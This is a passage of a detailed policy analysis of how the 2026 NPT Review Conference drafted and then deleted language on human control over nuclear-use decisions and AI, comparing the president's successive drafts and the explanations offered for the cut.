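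Those two governments' remarks are taken from the essay *The NPT can’t ignore emerging technologies anymore* (Schiff and Ashtakala, 2026), which criticises the parties for talking almost entirely about military dangers and neglecting civilian uses. Inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency already apply machine learning to large sets of data and published information. Researchers are developing detectors that could reveal an undeclared reactor from the particles it emits, which would help where inspectors cannot visit. Power companies in France and South Korea use AI in running their reactors.

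Schiff and Ashtakala thought discussing such uses could break up debates in which each side repeats familiar positions. They proposed an informal coalition of France, the United Kingdom, the United States and the Vienna Group of Ten. It would promote the benefits in national statements and working papers, call for technical talks on AI and verification at the conference, and set up a centre to train power-plant operators in developing countries.

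This argument could help or hinder the effort to include human control. Adding text on the benefits of AI would address the one objection that the pledge's three sponsors had made to Mexico's resolution, and might make it easier for them to accept a sentence on nuclear command in the same document. But delegations could also adopt only civilian proposals, such as better software for inspectors, report that the treaty had kept up with technology, and omit the harder subject of nuclear command.

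The stronger case for using the NPT is that a Review Conference works by consensus, so its outcome needs the consent of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the parties can ask about their commitments at later meetings. The Assembly could adopt Mexico's resolution over the opposition of most nuclear-armed states, but those states can ignore it because it didn't need their agreement. In paragraph 3 of the resolution, the Assembly itself stressed the need to develop common understandings at, among other places, "meetings of parties to relevant treaties".

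Four of the nine states that have nuclear weapons are outside the NPT. At the First Committee meeting of 30 October, Pakistan's delegate said his country was not bound by any conclusions or recommendations from NPT Review Conferences, and India's delegate ruled out joining the treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. A false alarm in South Asia would be as dangerous as one in Europe, but an NPT text could not directly reduce that risk. The General Assembly includes all nine states, but its wider membership had not produced wider agreement. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (April 2026) concluded that rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons limited what the Assembly's resolution could achieve. That divide also exists among the NPT's members.

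Some officials expected military AI to be discussed outside the NPT review. Russia told other UN members that it wanted to discuss the subject in the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, which meets under a different treaty. According to what looks like an automated summary of her remarks on Citizen Portal, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, suggested that the NPT review might not directly address military AI and that talks were under way in Geneva and other forums. The expert group deals with weapons that select and attack targets, so its work would not necessarily cover a warning system that gives a president bad advice.

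Elbahtimy doubted that the NPT could take up new subjects, observing that it was "struggling to update its traditional agenda". He noted that groups of states increasingly used joint statements, which do not need the consent of every party. Supporters of human control could do the same, but a joint statement would commit only its signatories, as the 2022 pledge had done. Supporters depended on the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, for a text that covered all five nuclear-weapon States. He had said that he would submit a draft early in the conference rather than in the last week.

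## Human control in the first three drafts of May 2026

Do Hung Viet circulated his first draft of a final document on 6 May 2026, in the second week of the conference, and revised it on 13 and 17 May. All three versions had a paragraph calling for human control, which the 2022 president's last text had lacked. The 13 May revision brought that paragraph close to the wording of the 2022 pledge by France, the United Kingdom and the United States.

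### The opening debate

When the conference opened on 27 April, several states voiced concern about bringing AI into nuclear command and control, but the topic was prominent in few statements, according to the Arms Control Association's *The 11th NPT RevCon*. More delegations spoke about past disarmament commitments, nuclear testing, the wars in Ukraine and Iran, and the expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

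The nuclear-weapon States were also unlikely to agree on a common rule among themselves. Christopher Yeaw, the American assistant secretary for arms control, told the conference that his government had sent Russia and China proposals on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. Sun Xiaobo, who heads disarmament policy at China's foreign ministry, said China had no interest in the multilateral talks Washington wanted, which he dismissed as a way of shifting the burden of disarmament. With little prospect of those talks, the president's draft was the most likely place for a sentence on human control that covered all five nuclear-weapon States.

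Four researchers held a side event on 5 May about emerging technologies and nuclear risk. They advertised it in WILPF's conference newsletter, grouping AI with missile defence and sensors that continuously monitor the whole globe. The president's draft came out the next day. He also treated emerging technologies as a broad group, and he did not mention AI in the passage on human control.

### The three texts

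*NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*, an unsigned and unofficial comparison, reproduces the zero draft next to Rev.1. A companion with the same title does the same for Rev.1 and Rev.2. Several phrases in the table also appear in accounts by the Arms Control Association, the United Nations and Elbahtimy, so the wording is probably reliable, though an unofficial copy may contain small errors.

| Element | Zero draft, 6 May (para. 61) | Rev.1, 13 May (para. 60) | Rev.2, 17 May (para. 59) |
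|---|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence | "notes the concern regarding recent developments with far reaching implications" | Same | Removed |
| Period covered | "Pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" | Same | Same |
| The conference calls for | "the effective maintenance of human control" | "the effective maintenance at all times of human control and involvement" | "the full and effective maintenance at all times of human control and involvement" |
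| Control over what | "over nuclear weapons at all times" | "over decisions to employ nuclear weapons" | Same as Rev.1 |
| Existing pledges | Nothing | "welcomes nuclear-weapon States' statements made to this effect" | Same as Rev.1 |
| Discussions | "transparent and evidence-based discussions among States parties" | Same | Same |
| Purpose of the discussions | "to build confidence on this issue" | Same | "with a view to agreeing measures that mitigate the risks" |
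| Technology named | "emerging technologies" | "emerging technologies, in particular artificial intelligence" | Same as Rev.1 |
| Examples of risks | "entanglement of conventional and strategic forces, and interference in communications and command and control" | Same | Removed |
| Benefits | Nothing | Nothing | "maximize the potential benefits of emerging technologies to the disarmament and non-proliferation regime" |

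In the zero draft and Rev.1, a separate final sentence called on the parties to work towards agreed measures against the technological risks. In Rev.2, the president merged it into the sentence on discussions.

### The zero draft: control over the weapons

The zero draft was short. In *The Clock Ticks Down*, Elbahtimy (2026) counts 16 preambular paragraphs, which state general principles, and 91 operative ones, and compares its style to that of a high-level declaration. The unadopted 2022 text had 187 paragraphs of review and 102 on future action. Having a whole paragraph on human control and technology in such a short draft made the subject fairly prominent.

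In paragraph 61 the conference would have called for human control "over nuclear weapons". This wording could cover storing, moving, guarding and maintaining the weapons as well as deciding whether to use them. But a government could also claim to meet it just because its weapons are locked up and only its leaders can release them, without addressing the software that informs those leaders. Russia's national report had used "control" in roughly this sense.

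The president also did not specify in this sentence who must maintain the control. In the three preceding paragraphs, on preventing nuclear use, reducing risk and no first use (a promise not to be the first to use nuclear weapons), the president addressed the nuclear-weapon States by name. Only those States could have carried out the request in paragraph 61, so the omission might not have mattered much in practice, but a government is easier to question later about what it has done if the text names it.

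The call for human control was firmer than the president's proposals on risk reduction. The conference would call for human control outright, whereas in paragraph 59 he only listed measures that the five nuclear-weapon states "could" agree among themselves, including lower alert levels and procedures to give leaders more time to decide. This difference was slightly odd, because people need time to exercise control.

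The zero draft's request for "transparent and evidence-based discussions among States parties" would have let governments without nuclear weapons take part. Russia had told the General Assembly's First Committee in 2025 that it wanted nuclear-armed states to discuss AI in nuclear systems mainly among themselves. Under the draft, Indonesia or Ireland could have asked how any of the five nuclear-weapon states knew that people were in control, and the word "evidence-based" would have given them some reason to expect more than a repetition of national policy. The draft paragraph set no date or place for the discussions and did not require anyone to publish anything.

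The two examples of technological risk in the last sentence have little to do with machines making decisions, and either could mislead a leader who was fully in control of the decision. Conventional and nuclear forces are entangled when they share equipment, such as a satellite that warns of missile attacks and supports conventional operations. An adversary that attacked the satellite to win a conventional war might seem to be preparing a nuclear strike. Interference in command and control means jamming or hacking the networks through which leaders receive warnings and send orders.

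### What delegations asked the president to change

Delegations made dozens of suggestions on the zero draft as a whole. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) reports that many states supported the draft's call for human control at all times, and that several of them wanted to add that the nuclear-weapon States must ensure human control over decisions on nuclear use. It also reports that several states thought the draft did too little about AI in nuclear command, control and communications, and about the effect of new technology on deterrence in a crisis.

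Supporters of some form of the language reportedly included the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and the Republic of Korea. Cambodia reportedly argued that states should not delegate the decision to use nuclear weapons to an automated system. These attributions are less certain than the wording of the drafts, and it is unclear which draft each delegation was discussing.

They do fit what some of these governments had done before. The Non-Aligned Movement had asked for human control in a working paper, and Mexico had written the General Assembly's resolution. The Republic of Korea had hosted the 2024 summit on military AI whose blueprint repeats the main words of the 2022 pledge. Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* names Switzerland as one of the leaders of a group that pressed throughout the conference for a robust, standardised framework on risk reduction.

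Cambodia's reported point was narrower than the zero draft because it covered only the decision, not the steps before and after it. It would also be the easiest commitment to get from the five nuclear-weapon states, since none of them claims a right to let a machine decide.

### Rev.1: control over decisions

The president circulated Rev.1 on the evening of 13 May and told delegates it was their best chance for consensus. He made three substantial changes to the human-control paragraph.

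Viet first replaced control "over nuclear weapons" with control and involvement "over decisions to employ nuclear weapons". Several delegations had asked for the text to mention decisions on use and to place the duty on the nuclear-weapon States. Viet's wording mentioned decisions but did not place the duty on those States. The delegations had also apparently wanted decisions added to the existing reference to weapons, but he replaced that reference. A government that objected to any outside interest in how it stores or deploys its weapons could accept the new sentence more easily than the old one.

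The phrase "control and involvement" almost certainly comes from the pledge of July 2022. US policy refers instead to a human "in the loop", and Russia had written of "involvement and judgment". In the pledge, France, the United Kingdom and the United States also covered "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The president left that part out, and Rev.1 mentions only the decisions. The three governments had therefore already promised more than the conference would have asked of them.

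Neither China nor Russia had joined the pledge. China had agreed with the United States in 2024 on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Rev.1 was close to that understanding. Accepting the phrase "human control" would have been new for Russia.

The second change was that the conference would welcome the nuclear-weapon States' statements "to this effect". All five had by then made a statement of some kind, so each could read the paragraph as approval of its existing policy. This made the text easier for them to accept, but if the parties had adopted Rev.1, they would have treated the statements as expressing the same principle despite their differences. China's white paper had linked human control to preventing unauthorised actions, whereas the three Western governments had covered the information that reaches a leader.

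The clause might also have been useful to states without nuclear weapons. If a government changed its policy after a Review Conference had welcomed its statement, other parties could have quoted the statement back to it. Some critics of nuclear weapons might still have disliked congratulating the states that have them. The paragraph kept the words "Pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", which Mexico had used in its General Assembly resolution to reassure such critics.

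Viet's third change added "in particular artificial intelligence" after "emerging technologies". Several states had pressed for stronger and more specific language on AI in nuclear command and control, and the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* presents the addition as the result. The concession was modest, because although AI became the only technology named in the paragraph, it appeared in the sentence about future measures against risk, not the one about human control. The paragraph did not specify which steps in a nuclear decision AI may perform or require that a person be able to overrule it.

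The president attached no security exception to human control in Rev.1 or Rev.2, but he treated some of the surrounding text differently. In the paragraph on risk reduction, he added that the measures should be "without prejudice to national security", which would have let any of the five nuclear-weapon States decline a measure on security grounds. In the paragraph on transparency, he removed the words that had addressed the request to those States.

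### The nuclear-weapon States and the paragraph

On 14 and 15 May delegations commented on Rev.1 in the Main Committees, and the nuclear-weapon States were open about much of what they disliked. The Arms Control Association reports these objections in some detail:

- China opposed the call to bring more countries into future arms control frameworks.
- France and Russia objected to the added urgency on disarmament because, in their view, it separated disarmament from the strategic context.
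- Russia and the United States opposed the paragraph on no first use.
- France and the United States rejected any mention of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright, and France also refused references to the humanitarian and environmental consequences of nuclear use or testing.

The association reports no objection from China, France, the United Kingdom or the United States to the human-control paragraph. It also does not report that the three sponsors of the 2022 pledge cited that pledge in support of the text. France, the United Kingdom and the United States issued a joint statement on 1 May, and the association cites that statement's proposals on nuclear testing. The association's articles are summaries written during the conference, so they could easily have left out a brief remark on human control.

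If the three did stay silent, it may have been because Rev.1 would have committed them to less than they had promised in 2022, and a delegation with many urgent complaints has little reason to speak about a paragraph it can accept. They may also have preferred to raise doubts privately. The American delegation had told the General Assembly a few months earlier that it would reject UN efforts to control AI, so the new reference to AI might have troubled it even if human control did not. The debate on Rev.1 tested the July 2022 offer better than the General Assembly vote had, because the wording was much closer to the three states' own, but the result is inconclusive without a clear statement from any of them.

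Russia reportedly opposed the reference openly, arguing that it was unnecessary. Its national report had described human involvement as a constant of its policy, which may help explain that view. If all five nuclear-weapon states already keep people in charge, another sentence would not change how they run their forces.

The argument has some force against Rev.1, in which the conference would have welcomed what the five had already said. But adopting Rev.1 would have turned those national policies into something the parties had agreed together. If the sentence required nothing new of Russia, Russia would have given up little by accepting it.

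Russia's complaint in New York in 2025 that nobody had defined "human control" would be a more persuasive reason for it to resist. If the text had been adopted, other parties could have used a term Russia had not chosen to question its practice. The paragraph also asked for discussions among all parties, which Russia did not want. Calling the sentence unnecessary would have let Russia avoid arguing about either point, though this motive is a guess.

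### Rev.2: a stronger adjective and a weaker follow-up

According to Elbahtimy, the Main Committees finished on 15 May without agreeing on any substantive recommendations and left the text to the president and the plenary. Viet circulated Rev.2 on the evening of Sunday 17 May. It was slightly longer, with 19 preambular and 93 operative paragraphs.

The human-control language moved from paragraph 60 to paragraph 59 after Viet dropped the paragraph on no first use. The Arms Control Association had predicted that removal, because Russia and the United States had opposed the idea and the conference had only days left. Viet was evidently willing to drop a paragraph that he thought could not win consensus. Since he kept the human-control language, he probably still believed on 17 May that it could win consensus, despite what Russia had said about it.

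He now called for its "full and effective" maintenance. "Full" made the commitment sound stronger, and it might rule out a system in which people control most of a decision and a machine controls the rest. But the paragraph gave no way of telling full control from partial control, so each government would have judged its own case.

The changes to the follow-up were more important. In the first two drafts, the parties would have held discussions "to build confidence on this issue", meaning human control. In Rev.2, the discussions were to produce measures on the risks of combining nuclear weapons with emerging technologies. This could be an improvement, since agreeing on measures is a more ambitious aim than building confidence. But the paragraph no longer called for discussion of whether the five were keeping people in control. A delegation could have raised the question under the heading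 of AI, but another could have replied that the agenda was technology, not national command procedures.

Paragraph 62 of Rev.2 recognised a need for the nuclear-weapon States to report on their disarmament commitments, but it is debatable whether human control is one of them. The paragraph on human control was in the section on Article VI, which would support asking for reports on it, but many states insist that managing the weapons safely is not disarmament.

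The examples of entanglement and interference were also cut, which left AI as the only specific concern in the paragraph. It is not known who asked for the cut. Any state that relies on dual-use satellites or might want to disrupt an enemy's communications in a war could have had a reason to, and so could a delegation that wanted a shorter text.

They were replaced by a call to "maximize the potential benefits" of emerging technologies for disarmament and non-proliferation. The new clause looks like an attempt to address the complaint by France, the United Kingdom and the United States that the General Assembly's resolution had too little on the benefits of AI, though there is no evidence that any of the three requested it.

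The clause would have met the complaint only in part. It covers benefits to non-proliferation, such as better analysis of inspection data and software that helps to verify the dismantling of warheads. It does not obviously include benefits to a nuclear force, such as using AI to help officers recognise a false alarm or to advise a leader. The General Assembly had already mentioned advantages for verification in its preamble, and the three had still voted against. Rev.2 moved that kind of benefit into the operative text, where it would have had more weight, and put it next to a sentence on human control that was closer to their own wording.

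### The plenary of 18 May

Viet opened the debate on Rev.2 on Monday 18 May. According to an automatic transcript of the morning meeting by the United Nations (2026), which is not an official record, nobody had been nominated to chair the drafting committee, so the plenary would negotiate the text itself. Viet planned for delegations to go through it in order, starting with the preamble, and asked them to make concrete proposals and respond to one another's.

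Delegations began with the first three preambular paragraphs. Russia and China wanted to restore the zero draft's description of the treaty in the first paragraph. Mexico and South Africa preferred the new version, which put disarmament first. The United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026), another automatic transcript, records that by the afternoon delegations were disputing whether a paragraph copied from Article IV needed a reminder that states must comply with the rest of the treaty.

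Russia objected that day to a preambular paragraph that applied the principles of irreversibility, verifiability and transparency particularly to disarmament by the nuclear-weapon States. It wanted them to apply to every party and every obligation. The objection bore indirectly on human control, because a call for human control over nuclear weapons cannot be extended to every party. Only states that have the weapons can carry it out, so a government that disliked being singled out would have to accept the sentence or ask for its removal.

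China's delegate, who was still waiting for instructions from Beijing, suggested that everyone cut disputed text and concentrate on what could win agreement. This was reasonable advice with four days left, but it endangered any paragraph that had many mild supporters and at least one objector, because the supporters would have to decide whether keeping it was worth risking the document.

Elbahtimy reports that the two sessions ended before delegations had finished commenting on the preamble. Human control was in the 59th operative paragraph, the 78th of 112 in the whole text, so the open debate never reached it. Elbahtimy argues that the method was at fault, because governments care strongly about a few issues and need to trade across them, which they cannot do one paragraph at a time. On 19 May, after a brief meeting, Viet moved the negotiations into private sessions, with no broadcast and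 no observers from non-governmental or international organisations.

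## The deletion of the human-control language and the end of the 2026 conference

Do Hung Viet removed the paragraph on human control sometime between the evening of 17 May, when he circulated Rev.2, and the night of 20 May, when the secretariat sent out Rev.3. The final draft of 22 May did not restore it. The conference failed later that day, mainly because the United States and Iran could not agree on a paragraph about Iran's nuclear programme. The removal of the human-control paragraph did not cause the failure.

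### When the paragraph went

Rev.3 was less than half the length of Rev.2. Elbahtimy, who analysed it on 21 May, counts 7 preambular and 45 operative paragraphs, down from 19 and 93. He reports that Viet had removed all explicit language on human control, leaving only "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" as one item in a longer list of topics for risk reduction.

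*The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026) instead gives the impression that the language on AI in nuclear command and control was cut in the final draft of 22 May, because it mentions the loss while describing that draft. Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), had compared Rev.3 and the final draft paragraph by paragraph, so his account deserves some weight. But Elbahtimy described the cut before the final draft came out, so Viet must have made it earlier.

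Other accounts of the last night support the earlier date. Elbahtimy's list of notable deletions between Rev.3 and the final draft does not include human control. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that Viet dropped two paragraphs in the final round, one on North Korea and one on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine. The United Nations press release on the close of the conference describes the phrase about "risks and benefits" as part of the final text. Rauf was probably listing what the final draft lacked compared with all the earlier drafts, not only what had changed overnight.

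| Subject | Rev.2, 17 May | Rev.3, 21 May | Final draft, 22 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | "full and effective maintenance at all times" | Nothing | Nothing |
| Emerging technologies | Discussions among all parties, aimed at agreed measures; AI named | "discussions on risks and benefits" | Same phrase |
| Nuclear risk | The five should "agree to measures necessary to prevent nuclear war" | The five should "explore voluntary measures" | Voluntary measures |
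| Questions about national reports | A need for the five to report | A plenary session for each of the five at Review Conferences | Next review cycle only, in a "private plenary" |

The United Nations also lists as dropped the zero draft's examples of technological risk, entangled forces and interference in command and control. But it compares only the first draft with the last, and those examples were already gone in Rev.2. Viet cut them from the paragraph on 17 May, and three days later he cut the call for human control, the welcome for the nuclear-weapon States' own statements, the reference to AI and the aim of agreeing on measures.

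### What the surviving phrase would have required

The remaining wording was roughly what it had been four years earlier. As with the president's last text of 2022, a government could have complied by attending a meeting, regardless of what it automated. The phrase also did not mention AI, which even the 2024 chair's summary had named.

Rev.3 also broadened the meaning of "benefits", at least in the phrase that Elbahtimy quotes. In Rev.2, Viet had limited the word to benefits for disarmament and non-proliferation. Without that limit, a nuclear-weapon State could have used the discussions to argue that AI would improve its own warning system. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had complained in 2025 that the General Assembly's resolution neglected the benefits of AI, and the new wording suited them better than the earlier drafts.

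It is less clear who would have taken part in the discussions. Rev.2 had called for discussions among all the parties. Rev.3 listed the phrase among risk-reduction topics, in a passage asking the five nuclear-weapon States to explore voluntary measures. If Viet meant only those five to take part, Russia had gained something it had asked for in the General Assembly the previous autumn.

The human-control language was one of several deletions in that part of the text. Rev.2 had listed concrete steps, including the "lowest feasible levels of alert" and agreements on notification and data exchange. Viet removed that detail and added that there were "no one-size-fits-all measures", according to Elbahtimy. He also removed the references to New START and a paragraph expressing grave concern about civilian nuclear facilities in Ukraine.

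Rev.3 offered another way to raise the subject. Each of the five would have had a plenary session on its national report at every Review Conference, and the UN disarmament office would have collected questions from other governments beforehand. France, Russia and the United States had all described human control of some kind in their national reports for 2026. If they had done so again in later reports, Indonesia or Mexico could have asked how they applied it. The five would have had to hear the question, though they could have avoided giving a useful answer. In the final draft, Viet limited the sessions to the next review cycle, dropped the requirement for "interactive discussion" and moved them to a "private plenary", which Elbahtimy takes to mean one without international organisations or civil society.

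### Three explanations for the cut

Viet gave no reason for this deletion when he presented Rev.3. He told the plenary on 21 May that the document was an attempt at consensus when "divergences seem to outnumber convergences", according to an automatic transcript by the United Nations (2026). He had been negotiating in private for two days by then, so outsiders have to infer who asked him for which changes.

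Russia's objection is the simplest explanation for the deletion. Rauf writes that Russia alone had opposed the language on AI in earlier drafts, and he writes elsewhere that Russia blocked it by insisting on a meaningless alternative. Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, report that Russia called the reference to human control unnecessary "and the text was dropped". Rauf blames all five nuclear-weapon States for the weakness of the final draft and is especially critical of the United States, so he does not appear to be blaming Russia to shield Western governments.

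Viet also cut the paragraphs on North Korea and Zaporizhzhia, which Flatoff and Kimball attribute to apparent Russian objections. But Rauf's word "alone" can only describe the opposition he knew about. Once Russia had publicly opposed the human-control paragraph, other delegations that disliked it had no reason to say so publicly, and after 19 May they could tell Viet in private. The American delegation is an obvious candidate, given its declared hostility to UN rules on AI, though there is no evidence that it objected privately.

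Sethi and Samudra connect the deletion with the General Assembly resolution of 2025, which no nuclear-armed state had supported. They argue more broadly that these states want to leave human responsibility for nuclear use unsettled, so that it can serve as a "bargaining chip" in later talks. On this view, Russia's objection was useful to the other nuclear-armed states, which preferred to withhold the commitment until they could get something in return.

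There is good evidence that the five nuclear-weapon states cooperated on the text as a whole. Flatoff and Kimball report that they "worked together to methodically eliminate" specific commitments to reduce the number and importance of their nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) says they forced out calls for disarmament negotiations and even the milder requests for transparency. Neither account mentions human control, which is a different sort of commitment because it would not have required any of the five to give up a warhead, and all of them already claimed to practise it.

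That last point is a problem for the bargaining theory, because a government gains little in a negotiation by offering a promise it has already made publicly without getting anything in return. The five could still have held back something more valuable, such as a common definition or the right of other states to ask questions, and a government might exchange that for limits on an adversary's missile defences. But Sethi and Samudra cite no official who described such a plan. They infer the intention from the votes and the deletion, and they name only Russia as an objector.

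It is easier to believe the weaker claim that the other four did not try to save the paragraph. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had the strongest reason to save it, because Viet had taken some of its wording from their 2022 pledge. Flatoff and Kimball quote a joint statement by the three, which they date to 21 May, the day delegates were reading Rev.3. The Arms Control Association had earlier reported a joint statement of 1 May with proposals on nuclear testing, and the two may be the same statement. The passages Flatoff and Kimball quote encourage talks on strategic stability and better monitoring of nuclear tests, but do not mention human control.

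The remaining explanation is that Viet cut whatever lacked consensus. He had already dropped the no-first-use language from Rev.2 for this reason, and on 21 May he asked delegations to consider whether they could accept each paragraph, not how it "can be improved". That approach favours one delegation with a firm objection over several with a mild preference. This explanation is compatible with the Russian one, since a paragraph lacks consensus only if somebody objects to it.

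However, Viet did not give way to every objection from a nuclear-weapon State, and other governments could overcome one if enough of them insisted. The United States tried to remove support for the nuclear test ban treaty but failed because most other parties defended it, according to Flatoff and Kimball. France resisted even a neutral reference to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, Rauf reports, but a factual reference survived in the final draft.

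Many governments had supported human control, but few seem to have treated it as a priority. Most likely, Russia objected, Viet was looking for paragraphs to cut, and the supporters had other things they wanted more to keep. One of the other four may also have privately sided with Russia. If Russia had already objected by 17 May, that would help explain why Viet kept the paragraph that day and cut it three days later.

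### Paragraph 15

Delegations received the final draft, CRP.4 (which Viet called Rev.4), around midnight at the start of 22 May. Only paragraph 15 was in brackets. In it, the parties would have expressed "serious concern" about unresolved breaches of safeguards agreements, called for a prompt return to compliance, and emphasised that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

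The American delegation insisted on keeping the criticism of Iran for breaking the rules, according to diplomats who spoke anonymously to Flatoff and Kimball. Iran rejected the reference to itself. It also objected that Viet had left out language from an earlier draft condemning American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities under IAEA inspection. The document Iran was asked to accept did not mention the attacks, which Rauf dates to June 2025 and early 2026.

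The morning plenary lasted twelve minutes. Viet went through the procedural report, told the parties that the draft "will not be able to achieve consensus" and suspended the meeting for more consultations, according to the United Nations' *(16th meeting) Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026), another automatic transcript. When the plenary resumed at about 5 p.m., he announced that he would not put the draft forward.

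If Viet had tabled the draft, either the United States or Iran would have had to block it publicly, depending on the wording of paragraph 15, according to Elbahtimy. Viet told reporters that he wanted to stay neutral, and that "no one blocked consensus" because he had seen that there was none. Rauf reports that the idea of not tabling the draft came from China. Some delegations thanked Viet for not deepening the divisions among them, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 9* (2026).

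Viet acknowledged difficulties with more than one section of the draft, but called the language on Iran "a very important reason" for the failure. Chatham House considers the Iran conflict the primary cause, while Rauf treats paragraph 15 as the trigger and the nuclear-armed states' resistance to disarmament as the underlying problem. Neither suggests that human control was a reason anyone withheld agreement.

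The governments most likely to have objected to human control seem to have been content with the text that lacked it. The American delegate said his government had been ready to join a consensus on the final draft. The United Nations reports that Russia deeply regretted that Viet had not tabled it, and Rauf quotes the Russian delegation calling it "a serious compromise". If Washington and Tehran had settled paragraph 15, the parties might well have adopted a document with nothing on human control. Opponents of a stronger sentence could then have cited the "risks and benefits" phrase for years as the agreed position. Because the parties adopted nothing, that phrase has no more authority than the wording of Rev.2, which supporters of human control can go back to.

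The United States made one attempt to save part of the draft, proposing that the conference adopt paragraphs 37 to 43, on the review process, as a separate decision. This would have kept the sessions on national reports, in their weakened form. Japan supported the idea, Russia rejected it and China objected to picking parts out of a package. According to Chatham House, Iran also opposed it, and it was Viet who made the request. The proposal failed, and it was the last one that would have let the parties systematically question the five nuclear-weapon states about their reports.

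### Closing remarks and later assessments

No account of the closing session mentions a delegation raising the deletion of human control. The accounts are selective and could easily have left out a sentence from a long speech. But several governments that had supported the language reportedly complained about other things. The Republic of Korea regretted that the document had no message about North Korea. Mexico accused the drafters of trying to "trivialise the use of nuclear weapons", according to Sethi and Samudra. Viet had changed a reference to the humanitarian consequences of using nuclear weapons to the consequences of "nuclear war", and Mexico's delegate pointed out that the known effects come from two bombs and thousands of tests.

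Rauf reports that Mexico also argued that calls for dialogue among nuclear-armed states are not disarmament measures and may even "idealise" a stability based on nuclear weapons. The surviving phrase on emerging technologies was a call for such dialogue. In a statement for the New Agenda Coalition, Ireland said the group had expected more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon States. The Coalition had asked for human control in a working paper before the conference, but the part of the statement that Flatoff and Kimball quote is about those states' conduct in general.

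Analysts paid more attention to the deletion than delegates did. Elbahtimy called it "a clear setback" for states concerned about AI and strategic decisions, though he expected the deletion to ease objections from states reluctant to accept "binding constraints on military AI". Most governments, however, would not have regarded the deleted paragraph as legally binding.

Sethi and Samudra found the timing striking, because the nuclear-armed states refused the NPT text only months after the Assembly had passed Mexico's resolution. They regard the NPT text as the softer of the two. It was softer in most respects, since it covered only decisions to employ the weapons and not whole command systems. But the nuclear-armed states had no veto in the Assembly, so the contrast between the two outcomes is less significant than it seems.

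Officials said little about human control in their reported remarks afterwards. In an interview with Kommersant published on 4 June, Andrei Belousov, who led Russia's delegation, blamed the failure on Israeli and American actions and political disputes. Viet told the Arms Control Association's annual meeting on 2 June that the result was "disappointing, but it was not surprising", and called for a broader international understanding of risk, according to the association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026).

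Chatham House saw more promise in talks among the five nuclear-weapon States, which it hoped would produce modest confidence-building measures on doctrine, crisis communication and new technologies. Such talks would be easier to arrange than another text for all the parties, and the five States control the systems in question. The talks would also exclude the other parties, as Russia prefers.

By October 2026, Arms Control Today had published a feature article on the subject, *Emerging Technologies and the NPT*, which concludes that the conference "failed to address the nexus between AI and nuclear weapons" despite the growing debate over the dangers of AI. This is correct about the outcome, but the parties had spent two weeks negotiating over a paragraph that did address the nexus.

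### The next cycle

The parties did agree on when to meet again. On 21 May, Viet had offered them a choice between a Review Conference in 2030, with preparatory sessions from 2027, and one in 2031, with sessions from 2028. The Netherlands, speaking for 31 states, proposed a third option, a 2030 conference after only two preparatory sessions, but it did not win consensus. The Dutch delegate argued that this would recover some of the time lost to the pandemic and improve continuity. Rauf called it a ploy to leave less time for holding the nuclear-weapon States to account.

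On the morning of 22 May the parties chose the later option. The first preparatory session will be in Vienna from 10 to 21 July 2028, the second in Geneva in 2029 and the third in New York in 2030. The Twelfth Review Conference will follow in New York in 2031. Any government can submit a working paper on human control at the Vienna session, but the parties are not due to consider another final document until the 2031 conference, nine years after France, the United Kingdom and the United States made their pledge.

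## What the competing wordings would require of a nuclear-armed state

A government that takes up human control in the next review cycle can choose from at least four wordings. France, the United Kingdom and the United States used one in their 2022 pledge, and Russia used another in its national report for 2026. Do Hung Viet included a third in his zero draft of 6 May 2026. Several delegations then asked him for a fourth, a sentence requiring the nuclear-weapon States always to keep effective human control over decisions on nuclear use. The Arms Control Association paraphrased that request, so the delegations' own words may have differed slightly.

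| | 2022 pledge | Russian formula | Zero draft | Delegations' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main words | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions | "decisive human involvement and judgment" | "human control over nuclear weapons at all times" | Effective human control, always, over decisions on use |
| Who is bound | The three sponsors, by their own promise | Russia, which describes its own practice | Nobody by name; in effect the five nuclear-weapon States, if adopted | The five nuclear-weapon States, if adopted |
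| Steps covered | Warning, assessment, advice and transmission, where "critical" | Not specified | Not specified; refers to the weapons | The decision |
| AI named | No | No | No, though the paragraph mentions "emerging technologies" | No |
| Express prohibition | None | None | None | None |

None of the formulas contains an explicit prohibition, so readers have to infer any prohibition from a duty to keep people in control. In Rev.1 and Rev.2, Viet replaced control over the weapons with control over decisions to employ them. In the cases below, those drafts would therefore give much the same results as the delegations' proposal, except that they called for human control without making it a duty of the nuclear-weapon States.

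The bottom two rows would matter less if governments agreed on what human control covers. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report for SIPRI, finds broad agreement that people should stay in charge of nuclear decisions, but no clear definition of which actions must remain under human oversight. The European Leadership Network (2025), a London think tank, sees a similar implicit agreement among the five nuclear-weapon States. They seem to accept that nuclear decisions cannot be fully autonomous, but foresee several ways for AI to support the people who make them. The hard cases are therefore mostly about AI's supporting role.

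None of the competing wordings covers India or Pakistan, although both have endorsed the principle of human control. India's foreign secretary told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that nuclear decisions "will remain under human control", according to the Arms Control Association.

### A false warning with ten minutes to decide

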